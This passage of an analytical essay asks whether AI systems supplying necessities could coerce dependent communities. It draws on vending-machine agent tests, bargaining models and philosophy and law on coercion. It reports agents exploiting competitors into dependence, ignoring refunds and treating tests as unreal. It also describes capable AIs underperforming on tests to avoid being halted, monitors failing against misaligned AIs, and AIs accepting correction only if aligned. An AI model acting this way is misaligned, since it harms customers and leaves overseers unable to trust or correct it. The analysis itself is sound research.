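These results are much weaker evidence about necessities. A competitor with no chocolate bars loses some sales, and its customers walk to another machine. A model that exploits a competitor in this way might still refuse to cut off a hospital. Fable 5 did refuse to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. But Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depended on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, not on how much harm it did. If that is right, dependence is a worrying case, because a supplier that slowly becomes indispensable through low prices and good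 service looks exactly like an honest one.

The models often treat the exercise as unreal, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. Fable 5 reasoned that it did not have to pay customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". Its successor, Fable 5.2, took this further in November. It remembered details of the paper behind the test, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. It suspected a trap when a supplier went bankrupt, and it took a customer's complaint for an exam question. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and came twelfth. Such suspicion could make a model behave worse than in a real business, because it believes nobody will be hurt, or better, because it expects to be watched.

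The results also don't show that a model would exploit people without being pushed to. Andon Labs told the agents that only their bank balance counted, and gave them little reason to worry about complaints. In the July games, every report to management got the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and no action ever followed. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore refund requests because there was no clear penalty. Real power companies have regulators, but many also have profit targets, so the instruction is not far-fetched.

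Clearly instructing AI systems not to coerce may help. TechRepublic reports that such an instruction reduced the most extreme behaviour in every model tested in the Manager Coercion Benchmark, which tests AI systems that manage other AI systems. A customer gets that protection only if whoever writes the AI's instructions includes it.

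## Would a far more capable AI still need to offer people acceptable terms?

The agents in the vending tests needed their customers' money, and a supplier that charges the town 110 needs the town to be able to pay again next year. An AI that could make everything it wanted by itself would not need anyone to pay, so it would have a reason to offer people decent terms only if they could hurt it badly enough or if it cared about them.

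### What the AI gains from people

In Mohseni's model, people and an AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. The AI's capability, κ (kappa), is how much of its goal it achieves per unit of resources. The AI is fully productive only if people get at least a share x̄, which keeps workers, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, its productivity falls to a fraction θ (theta) of the full level. So θ measures the AI's independence, from 0 if it can do nothing without people to 1 if people add nothing to its productivity.

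A share x of the resources is worth 1 − e^(−sx) to people, where s is how productive resources are in their hands. Before the AI, they had all the resources and s was 1, so their no-interaction baseline is 1 − e^(−1), or 0.63. Suppose the AI makes resources five times as productive for people, so that s is 5, and suppose x̄ is 0.1. People then need only a 0.2 share of the resources, which Mohseni calls x_h, to be as well off as before.

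An AI that cares nothing for people gets κ(1 − x) if it cooperates with them and κθ if it keeps everything and works alone. It will therefore never give up more than 1 − θ of the resources. A deal that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other is possible only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With these figures, θ has to be below 0.8. The AI's capability does not affect this limit, because an AI that is ten times as capable gains ten times as much both from cooperating and from working alone.

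Meeting the condition makes a good deal possible but does not guarantee one. Suppose people would lose half their baseline if talks failed, a fraction Mohseni calls δ (delta). Their disagreement point would then be 0.32.

| AI's independence (θ) | Largest share it would give up | What that share is worth to people | What people get if the AI has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
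| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 0.95 | None | No deal | 0.32 |

At θ = 0.5, people could get as much as 0.92 if several AIs were bidding for their help. But an AI that can make take-it-or-leave-it offers would give them a share of only 0.1, the least that keeps them working. That share is worth 0.39 to them, below the baseline of 0.63, and they would get no more even if the AI depended on them completely. Once θ passes 0.9, supporting the workforce takes more from the AI than the workforce adds, so the AI stops dealing with people.

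Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. The condition held in 62% of them, but exchange kept people above their baseline in only 37%. The AI's bargaining power accounts for the difference. These percentages reflect the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities, but they suggest that people could lose out well before an AI can manage without them.

Mohseni assumes that AI's independence (θ) rises with its capability, so the model does not show that AI will become independent. Mohseni also accepts that new kinds of work for people might keep appearing, in which case θ could stay low however capable AI became.

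### Comparative advantage

An AI might find it worthwhile to hire people even if it were better than them at everything. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) bases a hopeful forecast on this. Suppose that in an hour, the same computing power can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor or $2,000 by running an AI engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so it makes sense for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Economists say the human has a comparative advantage in medicine because the human gives up less than the AI does by practising it.

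The argument needs something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Computing power meets that condition because human brains don't run on chips, but energy doesn't because people need it too. Smith accepts that if the owners of AI could turn any amount of extra energy into more AI, they could profit by bidding up its price until other people could not afford fuel or food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed once people had more profitable uses for the land and labour they took up.

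Smith thinks this outcome is unlikely. Chip factories become more expensive with each generation, so a shortage of chips may limit AI long before a shortage of energy does, and most governments would probably step in before people starved. But in a 2026 repost of the essay, Smith puts more weight on the exception, describing the main economic danger as AI taking the land and energy that people need, and calling for some legal limit on data centres' use of them.

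The exception covers exactly the goods that an AI supplier of necessities would control. In Bengal, rural labourers still had work to sell in 1943, but their wages no longer bought enough rice. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a reply to this kind of argument, points out that the principle does not guarantee that jobs will pay above any particular level. In Mohseni's model, comparative advantage means only that people add something, so θ is below 1. If their work raises the AI's productivity from 95% of its full level to 100%, a selfish AI would give up at most 5% of the resources for it, but people in the example need 20%.

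Smith's forecast also assumes that people own the AI, so at least some of them receive its profits. If AI systems owned themselves, people would lose that income as well.

### An AI that needs nothing from people

At full independence, where θ is 1, everything that people keep is a loss to an AI that doesn't care about them. People may still get a good deal if they can do the AI enough damage. Mohseni measures the damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources, and finds that it has to exceed x_h, which is 20% in the example. If people can destroy 3 units of output, that is 30% of what an AI with a capability of 10 could produce, but only 0.3% once its capability reaches 1,000. Similarly, if the town controlled the plant's cooling water, cutting it off would matter a great deal to a supplier with only that plant, but very little if the supplier had a thousand plants.

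Otherwise people depend on the AI's alignment, α, which is the weight it gives to their well-being, with 1 − α left for its own goal. If an AI with a capability of 10 leaves people a fifth of the resources, it gives up 2 units of its goal and people get 0.63 units of well-being. It will do this only if it values a unit of their well-being at least 3.2 times as much as a unit of its goal, so α must be at least 0.76. At a capability of 1,000, the AI gives up 200 units for the same 0.63, so α must be at least 0.997.

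These are minimums under any method of bargaining. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the requirements are about 0.84 and 0.998. The important result is that the requirement gets closer and closer to perfect alignment. The exact numbers depend on the units used to measure each side's payoff, so an α of 0.76 does not mean that an AI is "76% aligned".

That result depends on what Mohseni calls the premise of insatiable goals. The AI must keep finding uses for more resources, and those uses must become ever more valuable compared with what people would do with the same resources. An AI whose only goal was to run one chess tournament would soon have enough. The requirement also stops rising if people's productivity keeps pace with the AI's. If s rose to 500 while capability rose to 1,000, people would need only 0.2% of the resources, and the minimum α would fall back to 0.76. Mohseni doubts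 that people's productivity could keep pace forever, because they need some land, food and energy however good their technology is.

Alignment also has to last. Suppose well-aligned AIs leave people 20% of their resources while badly aligned ones keep everything, and AIs multiply in proportion to what they keep. The badly aligned ones will spread unless penalties take at least 20% of their resources on average. If an AI that gets caught loses half its resources, monitors have to catch at least 40% of offenders. Suppose the monitors are AIs from the same population, and they catch 80% of offenders when all of them are well aligned and proportionally fewer as that share falls. Once more than half the population is badly aligned, the monitors will catch fewer than 40%, and bad alignment will keep spreading.

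### Would it leave people alone?

An AI that needs nothing from people may also have no reason to harm them. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) compares people in such a future to today's hunter-gatherers. Modern states could easily destroy the remaining hunter-gatherer groups but would gain almost nothing by doing so, because those groups rarely get in anyone's way. As people became less important to the economy, AIs could harm them more easily but would gain less from it.

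Mohseni agrees that people keep their baseline if the AI can get everything it wants without touching what they have. That depends on how much the AI wants. An AI that outbids people for land and electricity leaves them worse off even if it isn't hostile to them. Barnett considers a similar objection, that people kill wild animals by clearing forests without meaning to harm them, but doubts that AIs would treat people that way.

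Dependence makes being left alone much more dangerous. If the AI supplier loses interest in the town and uses the plant's electricity for its own computing, a town with working generators goes back to 40, while one that has scrapped them falls to −100, even though the supplier has only stopped selling. Hunter-gatherers can survive being ignored because they never came to rely on anyone else for electricity.

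Barnett also argues that even if AIs extorted concessions from people, people would be no worse off than if AIs had never existed, because the economy would produce so much more. Barnett admits to not fully defending this claim, and the town is a counterexample. The plant raises the total from 40 a year to 80, but at a price of 110 the town ends up with −10. A larger total helps the weaker side only if that side gets some of the increase. A critic replying to Barnett adds that an AI that has extorted one payment can demand a larger one five minutes later.

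In Barnett's less-than-ideal future, people might at least get a comfortable retirement. Mohseni accepts that an AI with limited goals could provide this cheaply if it is all people want. If they also want to be able to correct the AI, that could interfere with its goal however rich it is. Mohseni finds that an AI with full bargaining power accepts correction only if it cares about people to some degree, and that it has to care more when correction is more likely to succeed.

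### Withholding from the AI

People can also refuse to deal. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, asks when a superintelligent AI with no concern for people would stop short of taking everything they have. In Thompson's example, the AI wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that people own. The model has four stages, and people's position gets worse at each one.

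People can punish theft, for example by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. If the AI believes they would do this, it prefers to buy its zinc rather than steal it. People would punish the AI only if doing so would leave them better off than letting it steal.

Thompson next assumes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals. If it takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival's territory. Suppose seizing everything brings the AI 10 this year and 2 in every later year, while taking a moderate amount brings 6 every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, it chooses moderation when

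d × (10 − 2) ≥ 10 − 6

An AI that values next year's income at least half as much as this year's therefore holds back.

In the third stage, people have nowhere to go. The same inequality applies, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. The AI does best by taxing them at a rate that keeps them working. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson's account of how autocrats rule. The AI might also commit to a fixed tax rate so that people would invest more. Thompson expects such an AI to be patient because software has no natural lifespan, although an AI that expects its developers to replace it soon might not be.

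This protects what people produce, but it may not protect the people themselves. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning could lead an AI to act as a rational slave-owner, providing food, healthcare and education whenever they raised output. It would have no such reason to look after anyone too old or too ill to work.

In the last stage the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so the prospect of income next year no longer restrains it. People respond by producing just enough to live on. The AI cannot steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it has to pay in advance if it wants more. Suppose trade is worth 8 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6. Because the zinc arrives later, the AI pays only if 8 later is worth at least 6 to it now. If it isn't, the AI ignores people and they live at subsistence level. Thompson adapts this from the economist Peter Leeson's work on how producers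 dealt with bandits in late precolonial west central Africa.

The threat works because people can feed themselves while they refuse to produce a surplus. Now suppose the AI also controls the food and energy. While the generators run, the town can refuse to work for the AI and still have 40, but without them, refusing means a year at −100. A patient AI may still pay in advance, because it wants the zinc and starving people can't mine it. But the payment no longer has to be better than an independent life, so it can be just enough food and electricity to keep the miners working. If the AI isn't patient enough to pay, or doesn't want the zinc enough, it ignores the town as before, but without food and energy the people die.

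In the last three stages, the AI's restraint depends on it wanting what people produce, and Thompson relies on comparative advantage to explain why it would. Thompson also considers a self-sufficient AI that harms people as a side effect, such as by polluting, and suggests people could pay it to stop. They would have to find something it wanted and could not easily make or take.

### Who has the leverage?

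Withholding also works only if people act together. If the AI needs zinc and ten towns can mine it, a town that refuses to sell loses the sale to the other nine. Mohseni shows that when identical groups compete to supply what an AI needs, each gets only its disagreement point, however badly the AI needs it. This reverses the earlier case, in which nine power plants competed to supply the town. Only a group that controls a chokepoint, meaning something the AI cannot get elsewhere, can hold out for more.

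The makers of advanced chips may have that kind of control, but most people don't. In Mohseni's example, 5% of the population controls the computing that an AI depends on. The members of this group stay above their baseline until θ reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about them at all. Everyone else needs an α of 0.81 to stay above their baseline even when θ is 0.5.

The difference comes from assuming that everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. If everyone else had the small group's advantages, they would need no alignment at θ = 0.5 either. Still, the example is a reason to be wary of plans to keep AI under control through chips and data centres, which may preserve human leverage while leaving most people dependent on the goodwill of whoever owns the data centres.

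### Promises made early

The best time to ask for good terms is before the other side gets stronger. For the town, that is before it scraps its generators. In Mohseni's study of the same problem for AI, people can halt its development between two periods.

Suppose s is still 5 and the AI's capability is 10. People have about a third of the resources, which is worth about 0.8 to them, and the AI produces about 7. If they let development continue, capability rises to 1,000 and the AI gets all the bargaining power, though it still needs some human work. As in the table, people would then get 0.39, so they halt development. If the AI could promise to leave them the same third, they would still have 0.8 and the AI would produce about 670. People have no reason to believe that promise, so both sides lose.

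A moderately aligned AI can make this worse. In one of Mohseni's examples, people halt development, leaving both sides worse off, in 65% of possible second-period situations when the AI doesn't care about them and in 86% when α is 0.8. An AI that cares somewhat gives people a very good deal while it is weak, so they have more to lose by letting it grow stronger. The problem disappears only when α passes about 0.995.

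A far more capable AI might not need to offer people acceptable terms. A binding commitment would solve this problem, but it would have to constrain an AI that may later be able to outwit whoever enforces it. The two sides would also have to bargain over the commitment's terms, and people will get better terms while they can still stop development.

People also have to know when to stop. If they would halt any AI they knew was highly capable, a highly capable AI gains by doing badly on their tests. Mohseni finds that when highly capable AIs are not too common and hiding is easy enough, all of them hide their ability, including the well-aligned ones. An AI that underperforms on purpose is therefore not necessarily hostile, and a low score doesn't prove that an AI is weak. Mohseni recommends also tracking how much of the labour, chips and power that AI systems need still comes from people.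 The town could similarly test its generators every winter, as well as the AI that runs the plant.

### Contract and property rights for AI

An AI that owns nothing and cannot sue has little reason to trust a deal with people. To prevent violence, *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. Under current law, a company may shut down or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own. This gives the AI a reason to attack first, and people a reason to attack before it does.

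In their model, each side gets 3,000 if both leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack. A contract not to fight would not help, because the winner would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for a vaccine. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

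Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. That is true only if the AI is patient. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 / (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only when d is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, though, an AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade. A harder problem is that trade does not rule out both sides attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so each has to trust that the other prefers to trade.

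The proposal is meant for moderately powerful AIs, for which fighting is still risky. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable to such AIs for a long time, partly because of comparative advantage. They accept that the rights will not protect people once people have nothing left to offer. People could sell their land and other resources for a while, but each sale would leave them with less to offer.

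Peace can also leave people badly off. If an AI owned the town's power plant, property rights would stop the town from taking its electricity, and contract rights would let the AI enforce a price of 110. Every year, both sides might prefer this arrangement to fighting, even though the town remained far below its baseline. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights would also make it possible to impose duties on them, because an AI with property has something to lose if a court fines it. The town would need one of those duties to cover the terms on which an AI sells necessities.

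## Can refusing to sell a necessity be coercion when no force is used?

If an AI supplier sued the town for the 110 it had agreed to pay, the court would be enforcing a contract signed without any threat of force. The supplier had only declined to sell for less. Even writers who believe in free markets have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this can be coercion, and much of their debate concerns people who own water in a desert.

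### The spring in the oasis

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that monopolists normally coerce nobody. He defined coercion as arranging people's alternatives so that the least painful one is to do what you want. They still choose, but they serve your purposes instead of their own. It therefore requires both a threat of harm and an intention to make someone act in a certain way. A famous artist who will paint your portrait only for a huge fee isn't coercing you, because you can do without the portrait.

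Hayek gives the example of someone who owns the only spring in an oasis. People settled there assuming they could always get water at a reasonable price. Then, perhaps because a second spring dried up, they find that they must do whatever the owner demands or die. Hayek calls this a clear case of coercion, even though the owner did nothing to make the second spring dry up.

Hayek is less sympathetic to workers. If your family will starve unless you take a miserable, very badly paid job from the only person willing to employ you, he says you are under great pressure but not coerced, as long as nobody put you in that position to make you serve them. He makes exceptions for periods of acute unemployment and for mining towns, where a manager can tyrannise a worker he dislikes. Still, it is hard to see why the only seller of water can coerce people when the only buyer of their labour normally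 cannot, since people without wages can't buy water either.

Hayek worries more about monopolists telling people what to do than about them overcharging. His remedy for a dangerous monopolist is to make it charge every customer the same price. That would stop the AI supplier from punishing a councillor who criticised it, but the supplier could still charge everyone a ruinous price. Hayek also thinks people are freer when sellers seek their own gain and take little interest in what buyers do with the goods. On that view, a supplier that wants only money threatens the town less than one that sells only to people whose aims it approves of.

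In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, a review first published in 1961, Hamowy (1981) asks what a reasonable price could be when no competition sets one. He asks whether the spring's owner becomes a coercer by charging one dollar a gallon, ten, or a thousand, and whether asking only for the settlers' friendship would also be coercion.

Using the method that Borenstein and colleagues applied in California, economists could estimate the town's competitive price at about 20. But we can't tell from that figure how far above it a price must be to count as coercive.

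Hamowy also imagines an owner who thinks the spring is sacred and will not sell its water at any price. This owner isn't trying to make the settlers do anything, so the refusal isn't coercion by Hayek's definition, yet it leaves the settlers worse off than an extortionate price would. By the same definition, an AI supplier that kept all the plant's electricity for its own computing would not be coercing the people who needed it, even if they lost everything.

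Hayek replied that Hamowy had misunderstood him. In *Freedom and Coercion*, Hayek (1981) adds that coercion must leave people worse off, in their own view, than if the coercer had not acted. An offer that gives them a new option doesn't make them worse off, "however high the price he makes me pay". By this test alone, the owner of the spring would not be coercing buyers, because they are better off with expensive water than with none.

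Hayek treats the oasis owner as a special case, along with the only doctor available for an urgent operation and anyone else who is the only person able to save a life. He thinks such people should have a moral and legal duty to help, even if they will not be paid, though they may charge a normal fee to those who can afford it. Because people in need have a right to count on this help, withholding it until they agree to unusual terms makes their situation worse and is therefore coercion.

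This explains the purpose of a reasonable price but creates another problem. In the book, Hayek refused to define coercion as a violation of rights or legitimate expectations, because people create those rights partly to prevent coercion. In the reply, whether the owner coerces anyone depends on whether the settlers have a right to the water. The AI supplier would deny that the town has a right to the electricity. The example has also changed, since the book's second spring dried up by itself, whereas in the reply somebody has "acquired control of the whole water supply".

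Murray Rothbard, a libertarian economist, rejected the idea that refusing to trade could be coercive. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Liberty*, available as Mises Daily's *F.A. Hayek and the Concept of Coercion*, he limits coercion to physical violence, or the threat of it, against people or their justly held property. He argues that people who are free to make an exchange must also be free to refuse it, and that the owner of the spring did not poison the other springs and is not responsible for the desert.

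Rothbard applies the same reasoning to the only doctor in a town with an epidemic. In his view, the doctor has the right to charge whatever patients will pay, or to leave. He argues that anyone who calls this coercion implies that the patients may force the doctor to treat them, which would be slavery.

That objection is serious when it concerns making a doctor work, but weaker when it concerns making an owner sell water, since nobody has to force the owner to work. It is weaker still for a power plant that runs on software, unless the AI can be enslaved. Rothbard also assumes that if a refusal is coercive, people may use force against it. Hayek disagreed, believing that a nagging wife or a morose husband could coerce but that the government should not intervene. A town that calls its supplier's price coercive would still need a separate argument for seizing the plant.

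### The water hole and the cure

Nozick also believed that the owner of scarce water may not charge whatever he likes, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he bases this on a theory of what people can own and doesn't call the owner's price coercive.

The theory adapts an idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke, who thought people could come to own unowned things if they left enough for others. In Nozick's version, if taking something leaves other people worse off because they can no longer use it, you do not fully own it unless you compensate them. This condition, which Nozick calls the Lockean proviso, also applies to what owners do later. If you may not claim all the drinkable water in the world, you also may not claim some of it and buy the rest.

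Nozick's main example is the only water hole in a desert. He argues that nobody may take it and then charge whatever he likes. The same is true if someone owns one of several water holes and the others dry up through no fault of his. In both cases, Nozick thinks the owner never had a right to charge any price he liked for the last water, so there is no such right for an emergency to override.

Suppose a medical researcher makes a new drug from chemicals that anyone can buy, and refuses to sell it except on her own terms. Patients may die without it, just as travellers may die without water. But she leaves the patients no worse off than if she had never existed, whereas someone who claims the water hole deprives travellers of water they could otherwise have drunk. Nozick concludes that the researcher may set any terms, and that someone who buys her whole supply may too.

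Nozick also considers someone who finds a cure growing in a remote place and takes all of it. At first this harms nobody, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone else would have found it, so he suggests limiting the finder's rights over time. He defends a time limit on patents for the same reason.

An AI supplier that built a solar plant from ordinary materials would resemble the researcher. If it had dammed the only suitable river in the region, it would be more like the owner of the water hole, because the town might otherwise have built its own dam there. So whether the supplier may charge a given price could depend on how it generates the electricity, even if the electricity and the town's need were the same.

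The protection is also weaker than it appears. Nozick compares people's position with how they would have lived if the resource had stayed open to everyone, which he considers a very low standard compared with the wealth of a society with private property. He expects an owner to leave people below it only in a catastrophe. A town that pays 110 still has water and a hospital, so Nozick might see nothing to correct.

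### Blocking the alternatives

Hayek's reply and Nozick's theory both depend on who has a right to what. The philosopher David Zimmerman wanted a test for coercion that did not depend on rights. He argued that people object to coercion because it takes away their freedom, so we should be able to recognise it before deciding who is in the right. If the town first had to prove that it was entitled to cheap electricity, its complaint of coercion would add nothing to that claim.

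Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, begins with proposals that people welcome but that still seem coercive. For example, a slave-owner who beats a slave every day offers to skip today's beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. The slave prefers this to a normal day and accepts. But the slave would have chosen to be free if the owner had not prevented it, and Zimmerman uses this to explain what is wrong with the offer.

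Zimmerman's main example has two factory owners on an island. One kidnaps a worker from the mainland, where there are better jobs, leaves him on the beach, and offers him a terrible job as an alternative to starving. The other had nothing to do with the kidnapping but sees the worker's trouble and makes the same offer before the kidnapper does. The worker would take either job. Zimmerman thinks only the kidnapper coerces him.

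On this test, an offer is coercive if the person making it is keeping the other person from a situation that they would strongly prefer and that was feasible when the offer was made. So if you quietly buy up all the penicillin and charge an infected patient an outrageous price, you coerce the patient. If instead all other penicillin is destroyed through no action of yours and you charge the same price, Zimmerman says you only exploit the patient.

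What counts as keeping someone from an alternative can be unclear. The legal scholar Lawrence Alexander objected that everyone would prefer to own all of society's wealth, and that any employer helps to prevent this by guarding its own. In *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers*, Alexander argues that even a job teaching for $10,000 a week would then count as coercive, because the employer won't let the teacher write cheques on its bank account.

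Zimmerman's *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, a 1983 reply, narrows the test. Stopping people from getting or making what they need by their own efforts counts as preventing, but refusing to hand over your own property does not. If the stranded worker starts building a boat from driftwood and the factory owner has it smashed, the owner is coercing him. The same is true if the owner anticipates this and acquires all the wood on the island first.

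Some refusals to sell count too. In another of Zimmerman's examples, a man is about to sell his factory when he learns that the buyers are workers who want to run it themselves. He backs out to discourage workers from setting up cooperatives and escaping their dependence on employers. Zimmerman says that because the owner would normally have made the sale, he is keeping the workers from a better alternative, even though the factory exists only because he built it.

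Coercion therefore concerns how the supplier gets the town to agree, while exploitation concerns how much the supplier takes from someone in need. As a rough guide, Zimmerman suggests that exploiters get far more than the least they would accept, while the other side gets hardly more than its own minimum. If the town has no generators, a price of 200 fits this description because the supplier receives 180 more than its costs and the town is no better off than in a blackout. At 110, the two sides gain equally, so the price would not count as exploitative under this guide, even though it leaves the town below its baseline. A supplier can also exploit a town without coercing it, like the second factory owner on the island, and Zimmerman accepts that this might be as wrong as coercion.

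### Depending on someone's goodwill

Suppose the town's generators are gone but the supplier charges only 30 and has never threatened anyone. Nothing coercive has happened. Even so, the council may hesitate to criticise the supplier, because the supplier could raise the price or cut the town off next year.

The philosopher Philip Pettit calls this kind of dependence domination. He takes the idea from the Roman republic, where a slave with a generous master was still a slave. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit defines one party as dominating another if it can interfere at will in the other's important choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire workers for their political views, but lets them speak freely at election time, still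 dominates them because they speak only with the employer's permission.

To count as domination, the power has to be unchecked and affect what Pettit calls basic liberties, such as managing your own affairs, moving home and getting the resources you need. For Pettit, people have enough protection when they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, even if they are not completely secure. The law provides much of this protection, but social norms or the risk of being shunned can sometimes restrain a powerful party well enough. The town might therefore escape domination without owning any generators, if something reliably kept the supplier from using its position.

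*Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013) discusses the philosopher Gerald Gaus's objection that if the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, any company that could ruin its rivals by cutting prices seems to dominate them. This account of domination would then condemn ordinary competition. Limiting it to interference with basic liberties excludes some of these cases, since a shop losing customers to a cheaper rival is much less serious than a hospital losing electricity, but not all, because a shopkeeper's livelihood may depend on the shop.

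A party can be dominated without knowing it, but Pettit thinks the dominating party must know about its power, because it cannot really use power it is unaware of. An AI supplier would therefore begin to dominate the town only once it noticed that the town's generators were rusting. Pettit contrasts this with the view of the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the deeper problem is being ranked below another person. Kolodny holds that only individual human beings can stand in such a ranking, so on that view neither a company nor an AI could subordinate the town.

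### Three versions of the town

Suppose the AI supplier makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer just below the most that the town would pay. How the town came to need the power differs:

- **Added power.** The supplier built its plant, and the town's generators still work. It asks for almost 60, which leaves the town with slightly more than 40.
- **Bought-up generators.** Several local firms owned the generators and rented them to the town. The supplier quietly bought each firm's machines and scrapped them. It now asks for almost 200, which leaves the town close to −100.
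- **Decayed generators.** The supplier sold cheap, reliable power for years, and the town let its own generators rust. The supplier asks for almost 200 here too.

| | Added power | Bought-up generators | Decayed generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayek: is it coercion? | No | Yes | Yes, going by the oasis |
| Rothbard: is it coercion? | No | No | No |
| Nozick: is there a limit on the price? | No | Unclear | Probably not |
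| Zimmerman: is it coercion? | No | Yes | Probably not, only exploitation |
| Pettit: is it domination? | Little or none | Yes, even at a low price | Yes, even at a low price |

Everyone can agree that offering the town additional electricity is not coercive, because the town can refuse the offer without losing anything it had before. The supplier may be greedy in keeping nearly all the gain for itself, but the town is not in desperate need.

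Rothbard gives the same answer in all three versions because the supplier never uses force. His test is easy to apply, but it cannot distinguish between a supplier that gives a town a new option and one that removes all the town's other options. The supplier that bought up the generators did much the same as the person who cornered the market in penicillin, so Zimmerman would say it coerces the town. If the council had sold the generators, knowing the risk, the case would be less clear, because the town would have been paid to give up its alternative.

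Nozick's examples conflict over the bought-up generators. He rules out buying all the drinkable water, and the supplier has likewise bought all of something the town needs. He also imagines a buyer who makes secret bids to every owner at once. But generators are made from materials that anyone can buy, and Nozick allows someone to buy the researcher's whole supply of a drug. His answer probably depends on whether it matters that the town has no time to make new generators.

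The decayed generators are the hardest case. There are three reasons to call the refusal coercion. First, Hayek's settlers also lost their alternative, a second spring, without the owner doing anything, and they too had relied on a reasonable price. Second, the supplier's arrival explains the loss. Alexander suggests that one party prevents another from having something if the other would have had it in a world without the first, and without the supplier, the town would still be running its generators. Zimmerman's accidental monopolist is different, because if he had never existed, his patients would have had no penicillin. Third, the people who suffer in a blackout, such as a patient on a ventilator, may not be the ones who neglected the generators.

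On the other side, the supplier only sold good electricity cheaply, and the town could have tested its generators every winter. If a product coerces people by being so good that they stop maintaining the alternatives, then tractor makers coerced every farmer who sold his horses. Nozick says in a footnote that his verdict on the last water hole would be different if the owner had taken special precautions to keep it from drying up. A supplier that maintained its plant while the town neglected its generators could make a similar claim.

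The town also benefited from the arrangement for years. If it paid 30 for seven years, it was 30 a year better off than on its generators, or 210 in total. At a price of 200, it is 140 a year worse off than on its generators, so it takes a year and a half to lose that gain. Until then, the town is still better off overall than if the supplier had never existed. A test that compares only the current year would miss this, though the earlier gains help the town little if it has already spent them.

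The supplier's conduct after the generators are gone may matter more than how the town lost them. If it charges a high price while the town builds new ones, it is profiting from the town's mistake, and "exploitation" seems a better word than "coercion". If it refuses to sell unless the town promises never to rebuild, it is keeping the town from a feasible alternative. The same would be true if it normally sold power by the month but stopped on hearing that the council had ordered new generators. On Zimmerman's account, either act would make the third version coercion, however the dependence began.

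It is less clear whether a supplier is coercive if it kept its price low so that the generators would rust. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a defendant with trafficking heroin and later offer to accept a guilty plea to a lesser offence. One believes he can prove the original charge, while the other knows his case is weak and brings the charge to frighten the defendant into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second prosecutor's offer is coercive, though he is unsure whether intention always matters. A supplier that planned to create dependence resembles the second prosecutor, except that the defendant never wanted to be charged, whereas the town was glad of the cheap power. The town would also have to prove the plan existed. It could not do so from its electricity bills and would need evidence like the reasoning Fable 5 wrote down in the vending tests about locking a competitor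 into dependence.

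## Do courts treat a lawful refusal to supply as duress?

Suppose the town has scrapped its generators and signs a contract to pay 200 for a year's power. In the spring, it asks a court to undo the contract. Because the supplier was free not to sell, the town would have to rely on lawful-act duress, a ground for undoing a contract that one side obtained by threatening to do something lawful.

In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a lawful threat can amount to duress in English law. To rely on this ground against a business, a claimant must prove that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused them to sign, and that they had no reasonable alternative. The town could easily prove the last two, but a lawful threat is rarely illegitimate. The familiar exception is blackmail, such as demanding money not to report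 a crime, even though reporting it would be lawful.

Courts have been much readier to undo a hard bargain when someone made it during a rescue at sea.

### Oil for a dollar a barrel

In August 1849 the American whaling ship Richmond, carrying a nearly full cargo after three years at sea, ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait. The crew escaped to the shore, but the coast was barren, winter was two or three weeks off, and the nearest safe port was 5,000 miles away in Hawaii.

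Three other whaling ships arrived within days. The Richmond's captain offered his oil to his brother, who commanded the first ship, and asked him to take the crew. Another captain said he would take some of the oil if there was an auction. At the auction, one captain bid a dollar a barrel, the other two bid 75 cents, and the Richmond itself sold for $5. The captains had no reason to outbid each other for the oil because the wreck held more than all three ships could carry.

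The Richmond's owners sued for the oil, offering to pay for its rescue. The trial court, in *Jones et al. v. The Richmond*, upheld the sale as a case of extreme necessity. The US Supreme Court declared the sale void in *Post v. Jones* (December Term 1856). There had been "no market, no money, no competition", and the Richmond's captain had to take what the others offered or get nothing.

The buyers argued that the sale was better for everyone than losing the whole cargo. The court replied that this reasoning would justify every sale to a rescuer. The AI supplier could make the same argument about its contract with the town.

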